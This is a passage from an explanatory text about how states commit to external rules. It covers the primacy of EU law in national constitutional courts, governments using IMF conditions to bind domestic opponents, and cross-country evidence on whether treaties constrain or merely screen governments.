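Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalized. He refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire to the new state supplier, ENEL, and argued that the nationalization broke the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. Italy's Constitutional Court held in March 1964 that the nationalization law prevailed because it was newer than the law approving the treaty. In July the Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that the member states had permanently limited their sovereign rights, and that if each state could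 override the treaty with a later law, the treaty would no longer mean the same thing everywhere.

Italy kept ENEL, so accepting the primacy of EU law required it to give up little in that case. Even so, its Constitutional Court did not let ordinary judges set aside conflicting Italian laws on their own until 1984.

Costa's case reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg through a reference. Any national judge who is unsure what EU law means may ask the Court to interpret it, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed normally must. The Court of Justice answers the legal question and the national judge then decides the case, so a government that ignores the result is disobeying its own courts. The political scientist Karen Alter argued in 2001 that lower courts helped to establish primacy partly because references let them bypass higher courts.

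The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also bring an infringement action. It sends the state a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally sue. A state that loses must comply, but the Commission usually has to sue a second time to get a fine. The EU has no police or bailiffs to carry out these judgments, so it depends on national officials and courts.

### Germany's conditions

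Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted the primacy of European law with conditions. The first case concerned a trading company that had forfeited a deposit of about 17,000 marks because it had not exported all the maize meal its licence covered. In 1974 the court said it would check European law against German basic rights as long as (*solange*) the Community had no comparable list of rights. It found no violation, so the company still lost its deposit. In 1986, in the ruling known as *Solange II*, the court said it would no longer make such checks as long as the Court of Justice generally protected rights to a similar standard.

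In the years between, the Court of Justice had developed a much fuller case law on rights. It had started before 1974, so the German threat cannot explain all of this, but the threat probably gave the judges in Luxembourg a reason to go further, and they could also meet the condition.

In 1993 the German court let Germany ratify the Maastricht treaty but warned that EU acts beyond the powers the states had conferred (*ultra vires* acts) would not bind Germany. In 2009 it added that EU law must respect Germany's constitutional identity, the core of its constitution that not even parliament may amend. A year later it promised to reject an EU act as *ultra vires* only if the excess was obvious and serious, and only after asking the Court of Justice. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler compared the standoff to nuclear deterrence, since neither court could carry out its threat without great damage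 to both.

The German court carried out its threat on 5 May 2020. Since 2015 the ECB had organized purchases of more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. German complainants argued that this was economic policy, which lay outside the ECB's powers. The Court of Justice approved the purchases in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the Court of Justice had reviewed the purchases so superficially that its ruling was itself *ultra vires*. They gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. Otherwise the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

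The ECB did not accept that it answered to a German court, but it let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. Parliament said in July that it was satisfied, the purchases continued, and in 2021 the court rejected an attempt to enforce its judgment further. The Commission opened an infringement procedure against Germany in June 2021 and closed it that December, after Germany had affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repeat. The promise had little legal force, because a government cannot tell independent judges how to rule.

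Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German court, defended the 2020 judgment. He argued that the member states gave the EU limited powers, and that if only the EU's own court polices the limits, nobody outside can stop those powers from growing. R. Daniel Kelemen, Laurent Pech and other scholars replied in a joint statement that national courts can never override the Court of Justice, because EU law would no longer be common to its members if each country's judges could choose which rulings to follow. Their objection soon looked less theoretical in Poland, where Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki called the German judgment one of the most important in the EU's history and, the next year, asked the constitutional court for a much more drastic ruling.

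### Czech pensions and a Danish dismissal

Two other courts refused to follow a particular ruling without challenging the EU's authority in general. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, people who had worked for employers based in Slovakia became entitled to Slovak pensions, which were often lower than Czech ones. The Czech Constitutional Court required a top-up for Czech citizens. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that limiting the top-up to Czech citizens living in the country was discriminatory. In January 2012 the Czech court became the first constitutional court to declare a Court of Justice judgment *ultra vires* (beyond the EU's powers), reasoning that EU rules for migrant workers did not cover the breakup of a state.

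In the Danish case, a company called Ajos dismissed a 60-year-old employee and withheld severance pay because he could claim a pension. The Court of Justice held in April 2016 that the general principle against age discrimination overrode the Danish statute allowing this. That December, Denmark's Supreme Court ruled for Ajos by eight votes to one, holding that the law under which Denmark joined the EU did not give an unwritten principle that force in a dispute between private parties.

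Neither refusal had wide effects. The Commission did not take the Czech Republic to court over the pensions, and Denmark had already amended its severance law, so the Danish judgment mattered mainly for older disputes. The Danish judges had asked the Court of Justice for a ruling before refusing to follow it, while the Czech Constitutional Court made no reference of its own.

### Romania and Poland in 2021

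In Romania and Poland, the dispute was about judges, whom the EU relies on to apply its law. Romania had set up a special unit to prosecute judges and prosecutors. In May 2021, the Court of Justice set strict conditions for such a unit and told Romanian judges to disregard national rules that breached those conditions. The Romanian Constitutional Court ruled in June that ordinary judges could not review a law it had already approved.

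That December the Court of Justice added that judges must not follow Constitutional Court decisions if doing so created a systemic risk that serious fraud against the EU or corruption would go unpunished. Two days later the Constitutional Court announced that the ruling could take effect only after Romania changed its constitution. For a time, Romanian judges who followed the Court of Justice over the Constitutional Court risked discipline. In 2022 parliament abolished the special unit and removed the disciplinary offence of disregarding the Constitutional Court. This eased the conflict but did not settle which court has final authority.

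Poland went further. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed from 2015 to 2023, had created a chamber to discipline judges. In April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work on disciplinary cases against judges. On 14 July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that such interim orders on the organization of Polish courts violated the constitution. On 7 October, in the case Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had brought, it held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were unconstitutional. It objected mainly that this interpretation allowed Polish judges to check whether other judges had been lawfully appointed.

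Critics considered the tribunal an arm of the governing party. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025) describes how this came about. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament elected three judges to seats that were falling vacant. In December the new parliament elected three others to the same seats, and the country's president swore them in, although the tribunal had ruled their election unconstitutional. A year later the tribunal chose its own president at a meeting called the same day. One judge was absent, and eight of the other 14 refused to vote.

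Poland was quietly withdrawing from part of EU law while remaining a member and claiming EU money. Its constitutional court told Polish judges not to apply EU rules on judicial independence. Some judges applied them anyway, and the authorities suspended several of them.

### The answer from Luxembourg

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice upheld every part of the Commission's case against Poland. It held that a state cannot use its constitutional identity to escape values it accepted on joining, such as independent courts. It also held that a national court cannot decide by itself where the EU's powers end and must refer any doubts to the Court of Justice. Finally, it found that the improper appointments to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal meant the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court under EU law.

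By then Donald Tusk's new government had dropped Poland's defence. The judges ruled anyway, because it is up to them to decide whether a breach has occurred, as Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* explains.

In its judgment, the ECJ addressed the limits on national courts separately from the Polish tribunal's lack of independence. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as ruling out both identity claims and *ultra vires* review for all constitutional courts. On that reading, the German court's position is as unlawful as the Polish one. Germany's judges have never accepted these limits, and the judgment gives the ECJ no new way to make them do so.

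Constitutional pluralists, including Neil MacCormick and Miguel Poiares Maduro, prefer to leave the question of final authority open, which gives national courts and the EU Court of Justice a reason to listen to each other. Kelemen and Pech argued in 2019 that this theory also gives autocrats a respectable excuse for disobeying EU law. Diritti Comparati takes a middle position, accepting dialogue over national identity but only with courts that respect the EU's basic values.

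The German and Polish cases are easier to tell apart in practice than in theory. The German court was independent of the government, consulted the Court of Justice before ruling, and set a condition that the ECB could meet by providing documents. The Polish tribunal acted at the prime minister's request and never consulted the Court of Justice, and the EU could have satisfied it only by ceasing to protect judges. Conditional acceptance like Germany's resembles an escape clause and may keep the enforcer within its powers. But outsiders have to judge whether a court is independent, which is harder to check than an exchange rate.

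### Poland's attempt to return

After taking office in December 2023, Tusk's government struggled to restore the commitment. The tribunal that the previous government had captured was still in place. Tusk's government ignored its rulings and, according to Brussels Signal's *Tusk government prepares to defy Polish president* (2026), refused to publish them. Presidents close to PiS could also block the government's laws. In June 2024 parliament passed a law letting judges again elect their representatives on the council that proposes judicial appointments. President Andrzej Duda sent it to the tribunal instead of signing it, so it never took effect, according to ICONnect Blog's *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*.

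Tusk called the December 2025 ruling a "green light" to fix the tribunal, Polskie Radio reported. Retirements had reduced the tribunal to nine judges out of 15, too few for a full-bench decision. In March 2026 parliament elected six new judges, but Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, swore in only two. The other four took their oaths in parliament before a notary, and the tribunal's chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski, turned them away.

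In May the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ordered the tribunal to admit the four judges. The tribunal answered that the European court had no authority to decide this, and a week later it endorsed the president's refusal to swear them in, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

By October Tusk's coalition had chosen eight judges, but Nawrocki had refused to swear in five of them. On the 30th the judges entered the building amid protests, and one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski for 30 days. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the presidential oath as largely ceremonial, which supports the new judges' claim to their seats. Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission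 also said parliament had the right to appoint them.

The tribunal, which the new judges now control, stripped Święczkowski of immunity on 18 November so that he could face criminal charges. On 26 November a disciplinary panel suspended him for 12 months, partly because he had ignored the human rights court's order, according to Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026). He rejects the decision and calls the judges "robed usurpers", according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026).

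The EU ruling strengthened the government's case but did not give it a lawful way to replace the tribunal's leadership. Diritti Comparati also faults the Court of Justice for not saying whether others may disregard the tribunal's past decisions. A future PiS government could argue that its opponents had captured the tribunal in turn. If the Commission decides that Poland has still not complied, it can ask for a fine. Poland's taxpayers would pay it, even though much of the obstruction has come from a president and judges whom the government does not control.

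### Slovakia's amendment

In September 2025 Slovakia's parliament approved a constitutional amendment that recognizes only two sexes and asserts national sovereignty over "cultural and ethical" matters. The amendment allows Slovak authorities to assess whether and how far EU law, including rulings of the Court of Justice, applies in Slovakia (Wahl 2025, *Slovakia under the EU's Rule-of-Law Eye*). The Commission sent a letter of formal notice on 21 November, giving the government two months to reply.

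The government says the amendment protects only powers that Slovakia never transferred to the EU. But which powers those are is disputed, and the amendment lets Slovak authorities decide. The infringement procedure continued through the first half of 2026, according to *Hold your hats, summer is over* (2026), a newsletter from the Slovak legal organization VIA IURIS. In July the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) still listed the amendment as a concern for primacy.

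Much depends on how Slovak judges interpret the amendment. The Slovak Constitutional Court's yearbook, *Ročenka 2025*, calls for especially disciplined interpretation of the new clauses and acknowledges that they may be hard to reconcile with European obligations. The court could still read them narrowly enough to avoid a conflict. The amendment is only a threat to leave part of the commitment until judges rely on it to reject an EU rule.

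### Fines and withheld money

The EU first fined a member state for ignoring a judgment in 2000, after Greece failed to close an illegal waste dump in Crete. Fines have since grown considerably. If a state does not pay, the Commission can deduct the fine from EU money owed to that state.

| State and dispute | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, waste dump (2000) | €20,000 a day | Greece paid about €5 million and closed the dump |
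| Poland, Turów coal mine (2021) | €500,000 a day | The mine kept running; Poland settled with the Czech Republic in 2022, and the Commission deducted about €68 million |
| Poland, disciplinary chamber (2021) | €1 million a day, halved in 2023 | Poland replaced the chamber in 2022; the Commission deducted about €320 million |
| Hungary, treatment of asylum seekers (2024) | €200 million, plus €1 million a day | Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission began deducting the money |

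Withheld funds are a much stronger threat than daily fines. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion that disputes over its courts had held up. Fines of €1 million a day would take about 375 years to reach that amount. The PiS government had replaced the disciplinary chamber largely to obtain such funds. But the Commission released the money after Tusk's government presented a reform plan, before most of the reforms had become law, so it rewarded the change of government as much as changes to the rules.

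The EU can also freeze money to protect its budget. In December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption and public contracts, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of this when a deadline passed at the end of 2024. In December 2023 the Commission unblocked about €10 billion of other funds for Hungary, one day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued. If the timing was not a coincidence, the Commission, as enforcer, made the kind of deal with Hungary that Schelling feared from the third party in his house sale.

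Deductions and frozen funds work best against countries that receive a lot from the EU budget. Germany pays in far more than it gets back, so the Commission would have had much less to withhold if the dispute over the ECB's bond purchases had continued. The EU cannot expel a member. It can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values.

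### Leaving under Article 50

A state that no longer accepts the Court of Justice can lawfully leave the EU. It gives notice under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union and then has two years to negotiate terms. After that its membership ends, with or without an agreement, unless every member agrees to an extension. The deadline strengthens the remaining members' position because the departing state usually has more to lose from leaving without a deal.

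Britain voted to leave on 23 June 2016, by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, and gave notice on 29 March 2017. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' consent until the exit took effect. Parliament rejected the withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, and the EU granted three extensions. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but EU rules continued to apply there until the end of that year, four and a half years after the vote.

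Britain mostly kept the commitment while it was a member. In 1990 its highest court set aside an Act of Parliament that conflicted with European law, and British judges never declared a ruling of the Court of Justice void. Resentment of the Court of Justice can therefore lead a country to leave openly even when its own courts comply. But it was only one of several motives for Brexit, along with immigration and the wish to make trade policy at home.

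The British government first estimated its financial settlement with the EU at £35 billion to £39 billion. The lost trade and investment probably cost more. Britain's official budget forecaster expects productivity to end up about 4 percent lower than if the country had stayed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that output was already 6 to 8 percent lower. These estimates depend on guessing how Britain would have done inside the EU, which the pandemic and higher energy prices made harder. Even a 4 percent loss is large next to the penalties for staying and disobeying. For Poland, 4 percent of output in 2021 was about €23 billion, roughly seventy times what the EU deducted over the disciplinary chamber.

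The Court of Justice still has a limited role in the United Kingdom after Brexit. It has final authority over the meaning of the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. British judges can also ask it about the rights of EU citizens who settled in the country before the end of 2020, in cases that begin by the end of 2028.

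## Programme records: governments that invited IMF conditions

In Poland, Donald Tusk's government used a ruling from the EU court in Luxembourg against a tribunal and a president it could not overrule. Some leaders have used the IMF similarly. A leader whose opponents can block a reform may want the conditions attached to an IMF loan (conditionality) at least as much as the money.

### Binding the opposition

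Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes leaders as playing a two-level game, in which they bargain with foreigners and must also win approval at home. A negotiator whose parliament is hard to please can hold out for better terms abroad. Pressure from abroad can also change what parliament will accept. In Italy's talks with the IMF in 1974 and 1977, one of Putnam's examples, conservatives used the IMF's demands to pass policies they could not otherwise have passed. Even the unions and the Communists reportedly favored the austerity and found the demands useful in dealing with their own members.

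Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, explains why inviting IMF conditions can help a government get measures through its legislature. A finance minister can usually sign an agreement with the IMF without asking the legislature, although the legislature must pass many of the promised measures. Once the agreement is signed, voting them down does more damage, because the IMF may stop the loan, creditor governments rarely reschedule the debts of a country whose IMF programme has failed, and investors may leave.

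Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget deficit is 6 percent of GDP, congress prefers that level and the president wants 2 percent. Congress will reject any cut. But if the president signs an IMF agreement, and members of congress think breaking it would be as bad as 3 points of cuts, they will accept a deficit target as low as 3 percent. If the agreement requires 2 percent, they will vote it down, and the whole country will suffer, including the president. The president also loses some support by letting foreigners dictate policy, which Vreeland calls a sovereignty cost. If that loss outweighs the benefit of the 3-point cut, the president does better without the IMF.

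The agreement mostly constrains legislators, who never signed it. The president in the example would cut the deficit this year or next if nobody blocked the cuts. This differs from time inconsistency, where a government needs protection from its own later temptation. The agreement works only if legislators believe the IMF will punish a breach, and they have reason to doubt that if the IMF often grants waivers, as it did for Argentina before 2002.

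In 1983, Nigerian officials told the Financial Times that they wanted the IMF in order to "get the alibis to persuade the politicians". In public, President Shehu Shagari said that nobody would dictate to Nigeria. The IMF insisted on a devaluation he did not want, and soldiers overthrew him before they reached an agreement. The military rulers, who had no legislature to persuade, imposed most of the same reforms by decree, and Nigeria did not enter an IMF programme until 1987.

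### Uruguay in 1990

Uruguay signed an IMF agreement on 12 December 1990, although its reserves covered 7.7 months of imports, about twice the level in the rest of Latin America. It also had a balance of payments surplus and used less than a tenth of the $136.7 million available. Vreeland concludes that President Luis Alberto Lacalle signed purely for the IMF's conditions.

Lacalle wanted to cut the deficit, sell state companies and reform pensions. But he had personally won only 22 percent of the vote, his party held 40 percent of the seats in Congress, and the unions called four general strikes in his first months. Less than two weeks into his term, he announced that an IMF agreement was coming. In March he published its conditions, which included higher value-added tax, income tax and import duties. Congress approved much of this. The budget went from a deficit of 3 percent of GDP in 1989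 to a surplus of 0.4 percent in 1990, far better than the target of a 2.5 percent deficit.

Uruguay made nearly all of the adjustment before the agreement took effect, when the IMF had no loan payments to withhold. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that IMF conditions helped Lacalle get the adjustment through Congress. He may have succeeded by announcing the conditions early, as Vreeland thinks, but inflation of 112 percent gave Congress its own reason to act.

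Events in 1991 are better evidence of outside pressure. The IMF held back its approval of $865 million in loans from two development banks while Uruguay's Congress considered new taxes and wage adjustments. Uruguay wanted these loans, which were more than six times the size of the IMF's own, to buy back foreign debt. Lacalle therefore also had a financial reason to want the IMF's approval, even though he did not need its cash.

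The strategy worked better on legislators than on voters. Congress agreed to sell the state telephone company, but opponents collected enough signatures for a referendum, and about 70 percent of voters voted to repeal the law. Lacalle also failed four times to get his pension reform through Congress.

### Do opponents make programmes more likely?

*Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* shows how unusual Uruguay was. The 2003 article uses 7,011 yearly observations of 199 countries and identifies Uruguay as the country in a programme that least needed a loan. The case proves that a government can want conditions for their own sake, but it does not show that many governments do.

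Vreeland therefore tested the idea statistically. An agreement needs two willing parties, and when none is signed, outsiders rarely know which side refused. Vreeland's model estimates each side's willingness separately by assuming that some facts matter to only one of them. For example, it assumes that the absolute size of a country's payments deficit affects only the IMF's decision, because a large deficit can disturb the world economy. In data on 79 countries from 1971 to 1990, governments were more willing to sign when their budget deficits were large. When Vreeland allowed for low reserves to influence both sides, they influenced only the IMF. These results fit the idea that governments sign because they want help with cutting the budget.

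Vreeland (2004), in *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements*, studied veto players, the people or parties who must consent to a change of policy. In a parliamentary system, these are usually the prime minister and each party in the coalition. A dictator without rivals counts as one veto player. The table gives estimates from a version of the model that also accounts for past agreements. The last column multiplies the two estimates, which this version allows.

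| Veto players, including the leader | Chance that the government wants to enter a programme | Chance that the IMF wants it | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 54% | 9% |
| 2 | 35% | 32% | 11% |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 10% |

Leaders with more potential opponents seem much keener on a programme, but the IMF seems warier of those leaders, presumably because they can deliver less. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the number of new agreements hardly changes. The evidence for Vreeland's theory therefore depends heavily on how the model separates the government's willingness from the IMF's, and nobody observed either directly. The estimates also come from only 437 observations.

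Simpler methods give the theory some support. Controlling for economic conditions, a country's estimated chance of being in a programme rises from 41 percent with one veto player to 63 percent with three, then falls to 53 percent with five. But the number of veto players does not show whether they oppose the reform. In Vreeland's 2003 book, the effect also disappeared after he controlled for recent elections, the country's past programmes and the number of other countries in programmes. The theory is plausible and fits several cases well, but the statistics do not establish how common the strategy is.

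### Italy's external constraint

Italians call the strategy *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. Dyson and Featherstone (1996), in *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, studied how Italy negotiated the Maastricht treaty's rules for monetary union. A small group of technocrats who believed Italy needed economic discipline from outside largely made the policy, with limited involvement from ministers. *Italy and the Fiscal Compact* describes this tradition as a way to sidestep a "sclerotic political system". The negotiators also wanted to keep Italy at the center of European integration and reduce Germany's power over monetary policy, so they might have signed even without the domestic motive.

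The treaty required a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of GDP. Italy's deficit fell from around 10 percent in the early 1990s to below 3 percent in 1997, helped by lower interest rates and a one-off "tax for Europe". Italy joined the euro with the first group in 1999, and after that the other members could no longer threaten to exclude it. Its public debt has stayed above 100 percent of GDP since, which suggests that the constraint was strongest while Italy was trying to join.

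Politicians in other eurozone countries later described something similar. *Are economic adjustment programmes implemented and are they resilient?* (Moury and Ladi, 2023) draws on 129 interviews about the bailouts of Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus. Portuguese ministers said they had long wanted to reduce severance pay. A senior Irish civil servant said the government, not the lenders, had asked for a cut in the minimum wage. Only a few people in each government knew what the lenders really insisted on, so ministers could sometimes present their own plans to parliament as unavoidable. The interviews are valuable because few official documents would record this, but politicians may prefer to remember themselves as in charge.

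### Ownership and blame

IMF officials often say that programmes fail when countries lack ownership, which the economist Allan Drazen defined in 2002 as an interest in reforms "independently of any incentives provided by multilateral lenders" (quoted in Moury and Ladi). Conditions can still be useful when a country is divided over a reform. According to Vreeland, Drazen showed that an executive who wants a reform can use the promise of further loans to win over those who could block it. Without such a division, conditions seem pointless, because the country either wants the reform anyway or may drop it once the money has arrived.

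A government can also blame the IMF for cuts it could have passed alone. This is hard to distinguish from the two-level strategy, in which the reform could not pass without the IMF. Ministers say they had no choice in both cases, and it is seldom possible to know whether the reform would have passed anyway. Either way, blaming the IMF may cause trouble later, because voters who have heard that foreigners imposed a reform have less reason to defend it.

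Some reforms fade quickly, including cuts to public wages. Rickard and Caraway's *International demands for austerity* (2018) examines IMF loans from 1980 to 2014, about a quarter of which set limits on public-sector pay or jobs. Borrowers with such conditions cut their wage bills more than other borrowers did, but the cuts did not last. The conditions also affected which spending governments cut. Tanzania, whose 1996 to 1999 programme set specific limits, reduced civil service employment by 8 percent. Egypt's 1991 programme set only an overall deficit target, which the government met while spending 12 percent more on public wages. Bretton Woods Project's *Structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019) reports that general strikes in Tunisia led to the reversal of IMF-backed wage cuts.

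In the eurozone bailouts, by contrast, Moury and Ladi find that the five governments carried out most of the policies they had promised, and that most of those policies were still in place at the end of 2019, although Ireland's next government reversed the minimum wage cut. They count partly fulfilled promises as fulfilled and leave out the deficit targets. These countries remained under EU budget supervision after the loans ended, which may have made reversals harder.

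### How often programmes break down

In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis examined 763 IMF programmes that began between 1980 and 2015. Compliance problems interrupted 512 of them (67 percent), and 291 (38 percent) never resumed. They counted a programme as interrupted if a regular IMF review was more than 90 days late, or more than 180 days late for longer programmes, so the 512 include some delays that the IMF and the government later resolved.

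Their earlier study, *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis 2021), found fewer interruptions, 371 among 668 programmes from 1980 to 2009, or 56 percent. The later study has only 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions, so the two must classify some programmes differently. The share that never resumed is similar in both, at 36 and 38 percent, so it is safer to rely on.

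The risk of a programme being interrupted seems to depend on the type of condition. Structural conditions require lasting changes, such as selling a state company, whereas stabilization conditions set targets for things like the deficit. In the later study, the estimated chance of an interruption rises from 40 percent with no binding structural conditions in the first year to 89 percent with 43, the most in the data. Stabilization conditions have no clear effect. Troubled countries may receive more structural conditions and also be more prone to interruptions, so the researchers predicted each country's number of conditions from other programmes in the same region and year. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because neighbours often share troubles.

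The 2021 study puts much of the blame on the IMF's own organization. The department that knows the country drafts the programme, and other departments then add conditions they care about. Governments accept because they need the money and expect waivers. One Indonesian programme had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian said "everybody recognized it was impossible" to fulfil them all. Such a programme gives a reforming leader little leverage over legislators, because they can see that the IMF does not expect the country to keep every promise.

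### Argentina since 2018

Argentina's government, under President Mauricio Macri, turned to the IMF in May 2018 after foreign investors became less willing to finance its deficits. In June the IMF approved the largest stand-by arrangement (its standard short-term loan) in its history, and in October it raised the total to $57 billion. The government promised to reduce its deficit, tighten monetary policy and bring down inflation.

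According to the IMF's *Argentina Ex-Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement* (2021), the IMF gave such high priority to the government's ownership of the programme that it accepted the government's economic forecasts, which proved too optimistic. It also accepted the government's refusal to restructure debt or restrict capital flows, and the two sides did not agree on a fallback plan. The evaluation suggests that restructuring debt and restricting capital flows could have made the programme sturdier. Some IMF directors doubted this because the programme was supposed to win back investors.

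The programme stalled in August 2019, when Macri lost a primary heavily to Alberto Fernández and the peso fell sharply. The IMF had completed only four of the twelve planned reviews. Fernández's government cancelled the arrangement on 24 July 2020, after Argentina had drawn about $44 billion.

Macri's government wanted the programme, so a lack of ownership in Drazen's sense cannot explain its failure. But the government could not convince investors that its successor would continue the reforms. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office explains that the IMF requires loans this large to have reasonably strong prospects of success, including the borrower's political capacity to carry out the programme. The IMF's directors concluded from the Argentine case that ownership should mean support across society, not only in the government.

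In 2021 Argentina passed a law requiring Congress to approve IMF financing, so the president could no longer commit the country alone. In March 2022 President Fernández asked Congress to approve a new loan of about $44 billion, mainly to repay the old one. Many members of his coalition refused to support it, but the loan passed with opposition votes. Rejecting it would probably have meant missing payments to the IMF almost immediately, so even legislators who disliked the programme had a strong reason to accept it. The government promised smaller deficits, less money creation to finance them and higher reserves. In 2023 a severe drought cut exports, and the government missed its targets. It also cut taxes shortly before the presidential election.

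Javier Milei won that election and cut spending faster than the programme required. Argentina had a budget surplus in 2024, before the IMF approved its next loan in April 2025, so the new programme does not explain most of the cuts. It offered $20 billion over four years, including $12 billion immediately, and Argentina relaxed its currency controls. Milei had authorized the deal by emergency decree, which stands unless both houses of Congress reject it. The lower house approved the decree by 129 votes to 108, before the IMF and the government had settled the final terms.

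At the end of July 2025 the IMF completed its first review of Argentina's programme, waived a missed target for reserves and released about $2 billion more. The programme was due to run until April 2029, past the presidential election of October 2027, so the next government may have to keep some of Milei's promises.

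## Cross-country statistics: does tying hands buy credibility?

Argentina has tied its hands with a currency peg, investment treaties and IMF loans, but one country's history cannot show what such commitments usually achieve, so researchers have compared large numbers of countries. They agree most about inflation, which tends to be lower under hard pegs, meaning currency boards and the use of another country's currency. The evidence that commitments make borrowing cheaper or attract foreign investment is weaker, and several promising early results shrank once researchers accounted for the kinds of government that make commitments.

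### Measuring credibility

Credibility depends on what people expect, but no yearly survey covers workers and lenders in every country, so researchers look at inflation, interest rates and foreign investment instead. Inflation is easy to measure but can mislead, because a government may stop printing money while people still expect it to start again. In the inflation game, that combination produced zero inflation and a slump. Interest rates are a closer measure of belief, since lenders lose money if they trust the wrong government, but a high rate can reflect fear of devaluation, fear of default or both. The effect of a promise on foreign investment is hard to isolate because investment also depends on many other things, such as the price of copper.

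The selection effect is a bigger problem. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If mostly sick people take it, the drug may look harmful even though it works. IMF programmes can look harmful in the same way, because governments usually ask for them in a crisis. Treaties are more likely to look more effective than they are, because governments tend to sign the ones they already intend to keep.

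### Constraining or screening

Political scientists have debated this question most thoroughly over Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A government that accepts it must let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF seldom punishes a breach. Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that markets enforce the rule, because a government that breaks it loses its reputation with traders and investors.

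In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for those that had not. After controlling for economic conditions, Simmons still found that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

Von Stein used the same data but looked at when governments changed their behavior. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

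She then built a model to account for causes that nobody can measure, such as how strongly a country's leaders believe in open markets. She used it to predict how likely each state was to sign, and to test whether states that signed despite a low predicted chance also restricted payments less than expected from their circumstances. They did, so some hidden factor probably makes states both sign and comply. After accounting for this, she found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

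Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Governments may lift restrictions early because they know that breaking the promise later would hurt them, in which case the treaty causes part of the fall in restrictions before signing. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and pointed out that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be odd if governments were worried about their reputations.

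Simmons and Hopkins also showed that the estimates depend heavily on technical choices. They changed only how Simmons's original model handled the passage of time, and its estimate for countries a year past their last restriction dropped to about 12 points. That was almost the same as in von Stein's model, even though they had made no correction for hidden causes. They then matched each of 42 to 47 countries that signed with a similar country that had not signed and had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years.

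| Method | Effect of signing on the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 50 points lower |
| Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points lower |
| Model of hidden causes | 13 points lower in the first year, then almost nothing |
| Matched countries | 24 points lower in the year after signing (95 percent interval: 4 to 43) |

Matching cannot remove hidden differences, and the interval is very wide. The matched countries were also unusual in that many still had restrictions shortly before signing. In one matched sample, 66 percent had them the year before. The IMF generally wanted restrictions gone by the time a country signed, so part of the 24-point drop may come from the conditions for signing rather than from fear of breaking a promise afterwards.

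Later work that relaxed the assumptions in von Stein's model estimated the effect of signing at about 6 points for countries that signed, but found that it lasted around ten years. It also supported her view that signatories differ from other states. Signing therefore probably has a modest effect of its own, and these differences account for most of the 50-point gap.

A treaty that only screens governments, without changing their behavior, can still be useful. Von Stein suggests that the effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that would not comply, much like the nonrefundable entry cost in Martin's example. Lenders can then reasonably trust a signatory more. But this is little help to a distrusted government that hopes the commitment will make up for a poor record, because it has to behave well for years before it can join.

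The effect may also depend on who governs next, since even a sincere commitment by one government doesn't guarantee that its successor will comply. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Warren found that shifts in a government's partisan orientation, to the left or to the right, affected whether it complied with Article VIII.

### Inflation under pegs

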